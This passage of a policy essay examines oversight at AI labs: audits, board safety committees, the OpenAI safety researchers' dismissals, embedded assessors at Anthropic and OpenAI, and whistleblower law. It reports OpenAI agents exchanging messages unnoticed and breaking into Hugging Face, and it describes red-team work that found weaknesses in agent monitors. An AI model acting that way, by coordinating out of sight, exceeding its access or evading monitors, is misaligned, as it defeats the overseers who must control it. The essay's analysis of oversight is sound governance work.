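Audits of systems look like the best place to start. No test of the model itself would have revealed Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' platforms or OpenAI's missing monitors. An auditor could have found either by comparing a list of the places where people used the models with a list of the places where the safeguards were running. Such audits are also cheaper because they rely more on ordinary computer security skills than on rare knowledge of AI.

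Annual audits may be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. For example, the company could review its governance once a year and its monitors every quarter, and call for a quick extra review when something changes. More frequent audits are more useful but interrupt staff more often.

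The company also has to choose its auditors. Its own staff know it well and add little to the risk of leaks, but may find it hard to criticise their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but using one means giving more outsiders access to valuable secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent in-house head of audit brings in specialists.

Besides reading policies and organisation charts, auditors should be able to interview staff, read incident records and, for some questions, examine logs and code. Each additional person with that access increases the risk of theft. The company can reduce this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, setting time limits and letting them study the most sensitive material only in a controlled environment. The board would need to settle disputes over access so that management cannot use security as an excuse to keep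 auditors out.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

An auditor who reports to the board needs somebody on it with the time and knowledge to read the reports. The EU code's preferred arrangement includes a board committee for this reason, but neither the code nor SB 53 requires one. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such committees. A legal requirement would therefore matter more at companies without one, though it would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic from dissolving theirs.

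A compulsory committee would make it clear which directors have to ask about safety. It would also give the risk officer and the auditor a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Because every large lab would need one, no company could save money or time by going without one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set a precedent in banking by making risk committees compulsory at large listed US bank holding companies.

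The experience of banks and Boeing suggests that a committee alone is not enough, though. If a law only required a committee to exist, a company could fill it with agreeable directors who met twice a year.

A better law would require the committee to hold a minimum number of meetings, include at least one member with technical expertise, and have a small staff of its own. The committee should hire, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit, which would make capture by management harder. It should also be able to delay a release or an internal use until it has the information it asked for. It is easier for an inspector to check these requirements than to judge whether the directors made a wise decision.

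Even a committee like this would be weak in a company whose founder chooses the directors. The law could give committee members fixed terms and require the company to tell the regulator why any member left early. A founder could still appoint sympathetic people at the start, but would find it harder to replace one who had just voted for a delay.

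## How bad news reaches the decision-maker: staff dissent and outside assessors

Even a safety committee with fixed terms and its own staff needs others to tell it about problems. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one team had seen the agents exchanging messages, but the people who could have stopped the tests apparently never heard about it. A company can get such warnings from its own employees or from outsiders it lets in. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was in a public dispute about both.

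### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the break-in. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to promise to keep their models monitorable, so that people could still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

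Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the three researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. They had allegedly shared some of it with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers' accounts are more specific. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He says nobody explained what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual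 property, which he denies doing.

Wang's case involved an executive's email. On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues explain that Wang had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this to the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

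OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a note quoted in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They gave no details, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

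The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to stop making changes that leave its models harder to monitor, and to let staff keep discussing safety openly with outside experts, under clear rules about what the company allows. The research leaders answered that contracts with assessors were nearly ready. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to monitorability, but did not promise to avoid any particular design. They said they encouraged open debate, but did not offer the clear rules.

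Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers say that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak could therefore have shared something in good faith that a manager later considered off limits. Privacy about dismissals usually protects the employee, but here the employees themselves complained that they had no details. The committee could examine the evidence and announce whether it supports the decision, without publishing anything confidential.

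The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues cannot tell exactly what the three did wrong. As an invented example, suppose each person who notices a problem has a 10% chance of reporting it outside their own team, and fear cuts this to 5%. If 20 people have noticed, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 88% to 64%. If only three have noticed, it falls from 27% to 14%. Fear can therefore reduce the chance of a report by a larger proportion when fewer people know about a danger.

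### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company for a time. They have less to fear from its managers because they have careers elsewhere. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing them into AI labs and pledged that Anthropic would do so. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a looser promise than Altman's.

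Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how it builds its models.

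UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those on the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

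Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

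METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement and drew on a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. It is unclear whether the October terms were meant to cover this work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

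This is a respectable reason, since a safety report that speeds up a race would defeat its own purpose. But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might disagree. METR did at least list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier pilot study shows that removals need not be so extensive. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

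### What OpenAI's four assessors may see and publish

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly pursue their own goals, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire tries to work out what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The agreement terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro and a blog post by Mowshowitz.

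| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its tests missed? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
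| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, selected tests and safety case documents, for six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside models during training? | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

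An employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing cannot safely do so. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It has to find independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

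This procedure protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. It also lets the company keep an embarrassing fact out of the report when the only evidence is what people remember. Readers would know that something was missing but might not be able to tell whether it was serious.

Transluce works under a stricter limit. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one has deceived its developers. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or removals from the report directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. This may be worth more to the committee than a public report, because it gives directors information that management did not write.

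### The complaints, and OpenAI's reply

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' tasks were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks outsiders need to have these conversations because employees can tell them what they are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

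Before the Hugging Face break-in, someone who could read what different teams were writing on Slack might have connected the agents' messages with the July outage. To make the same connection, an assessor with a list of approved interviewees would have had to know whom to ask.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the employees they can interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce confirmed in its announcement that OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff embedded there. OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Korbak concluded that Altman had made an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

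OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

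Some limits are reasonable, because attackers target assessors too. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But security does not explain every restriction, since a company that trusts an assessor with an unreleased model takes little extra risk by letting that person talk to a worried engineer.

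Outside assessors can find weaknesses even with narrow access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Both tasks were specific enough for one or two people to complete.

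A small team will find it hard to work out what went wrong across a whole company. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or was overconfident. Full access to Slack would have helped only if the team had also had more time or people, because it would have given them even more to read.

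The most important criticism of the scope, made by Mowshowitz, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three of them study how models behave or how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, while Goodfire's looks more like contract work for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo and METR might notice a missing monitor, but nobody has the job of asking whether staff reported it or whether a manager ignored the report. An internal auditor or an assessor with a broader remit could do that.

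Like paid verifiers, embedded assessors may have reasons to avoid offending the company. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* advertises Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents, and an AI company could be a valuable customer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace, but it hopes to return for a longer assessment in early 2027.

### Three routes for a warning

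An employee who sees a danger can tell a manager, go directly to a board committee, or tell someone outside the company. The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on how these routes have worked at AI companies so far.

| | Up the management line | Directly to a board committee | To an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes if the first manager can stop the work, weeks if the warning has to climb | Days, unless a director or a member of the committee's staff is on call | Weeks or months if it depends on a published report |
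| Confidentiality | Poor, because managers can often guess who complained | Good, if the committee runs its own channel | Depends on what the outsider has agreed with the company |
| Risk to the person | Moderate, because a manager controls pay and promotion | Moderate to high, because executives may resent it | Highest, because the company can treat the warning as a leak |

The management line is the best first route for reporting an ongoing problem, because managers can switch the system off. But it becomes unreliable as the number of steps grows. If a warning has to pass through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on clearly, it reaches the top only about 41% of the time. A manager who fails to pass it on clearly may honestly think the problem is minor or that a colleague is already handling it.

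Writing to the board avoids those steps but may put the employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had sent some directors a memo criticising the company's security. By his account in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. The main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing another document with outside researchers. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

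Directors have not always made it easy for staff to reach them in confidence either. During WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal, staff had no confidential way to give the firm information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman had by then returned as chief executive, so employees with something damaging to say about him would have had to say it while working under him.

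Staff can lose the most by going to an outsider. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise the company later. Korbak, by contrast, was already working with METR on the company's behalf, but he says he lost his job because of how he did so. Outsiders also usually cannot stop a company from going ahead. An assessor can publish a finding or take it to directors, but neither METR nor Apollo can veto a training run.

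The routes work better together. An engineer could stop a test, report the problem to the manager and copy in someone who works for the committee, making it harder for anyone in between to lose the message. Anthropic's noncompliance policy already gives staff several recipients to choose from. Any company could also require management to explain a safety researcher's dismissal to the committee before it takes effect, and let the researcher respond. The committee would not need to decide every personnel dispute, but executives would know that directors would hear both sides.

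Few organisations seem to give directors that kind of information. In a poll described in Mondaq's *Speak-up Programs Are Widespread. Trust Is Harder To Sustain*, 88% of 778 respondents said their organisation had a formal policy against retaliation, but only 26% said it reported retaliation claims separately to senior executives or the board. The respondents were attending a webinar by a company that sells compliance services, so they probably paid more attention to the subject than most.

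In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

### Which warnings the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would cover many safety researchers but not every engineer who notices a fault. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law's rules on frontier AI, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can turn out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

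The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to METR, Apollo or journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

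SB 53 probably would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, but it might protect his internal warnings about monitorability if he gave them to the right people and reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial. He would first have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A court case could therefore reveal some of the evidence the company has kept private.

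Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a supervisor, whatever their job. At publicly traded companies, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to investors about safety. The EU's whistleblower directive, which mainly helps people working in Europe, covers reports of breaches of the AI Act and, under stricter conditions, can protect people who go public.

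None of these laws clearly protects an employee in California who answers an embedded assessor's questions too frankly. In its contract with the assessor, OpenAI could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest answer, with exceptions for a short list of secrets such as model weights and customer data. Staff would then have the clear rules that Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for, at least when they talk to assessors OpenAI has approved.
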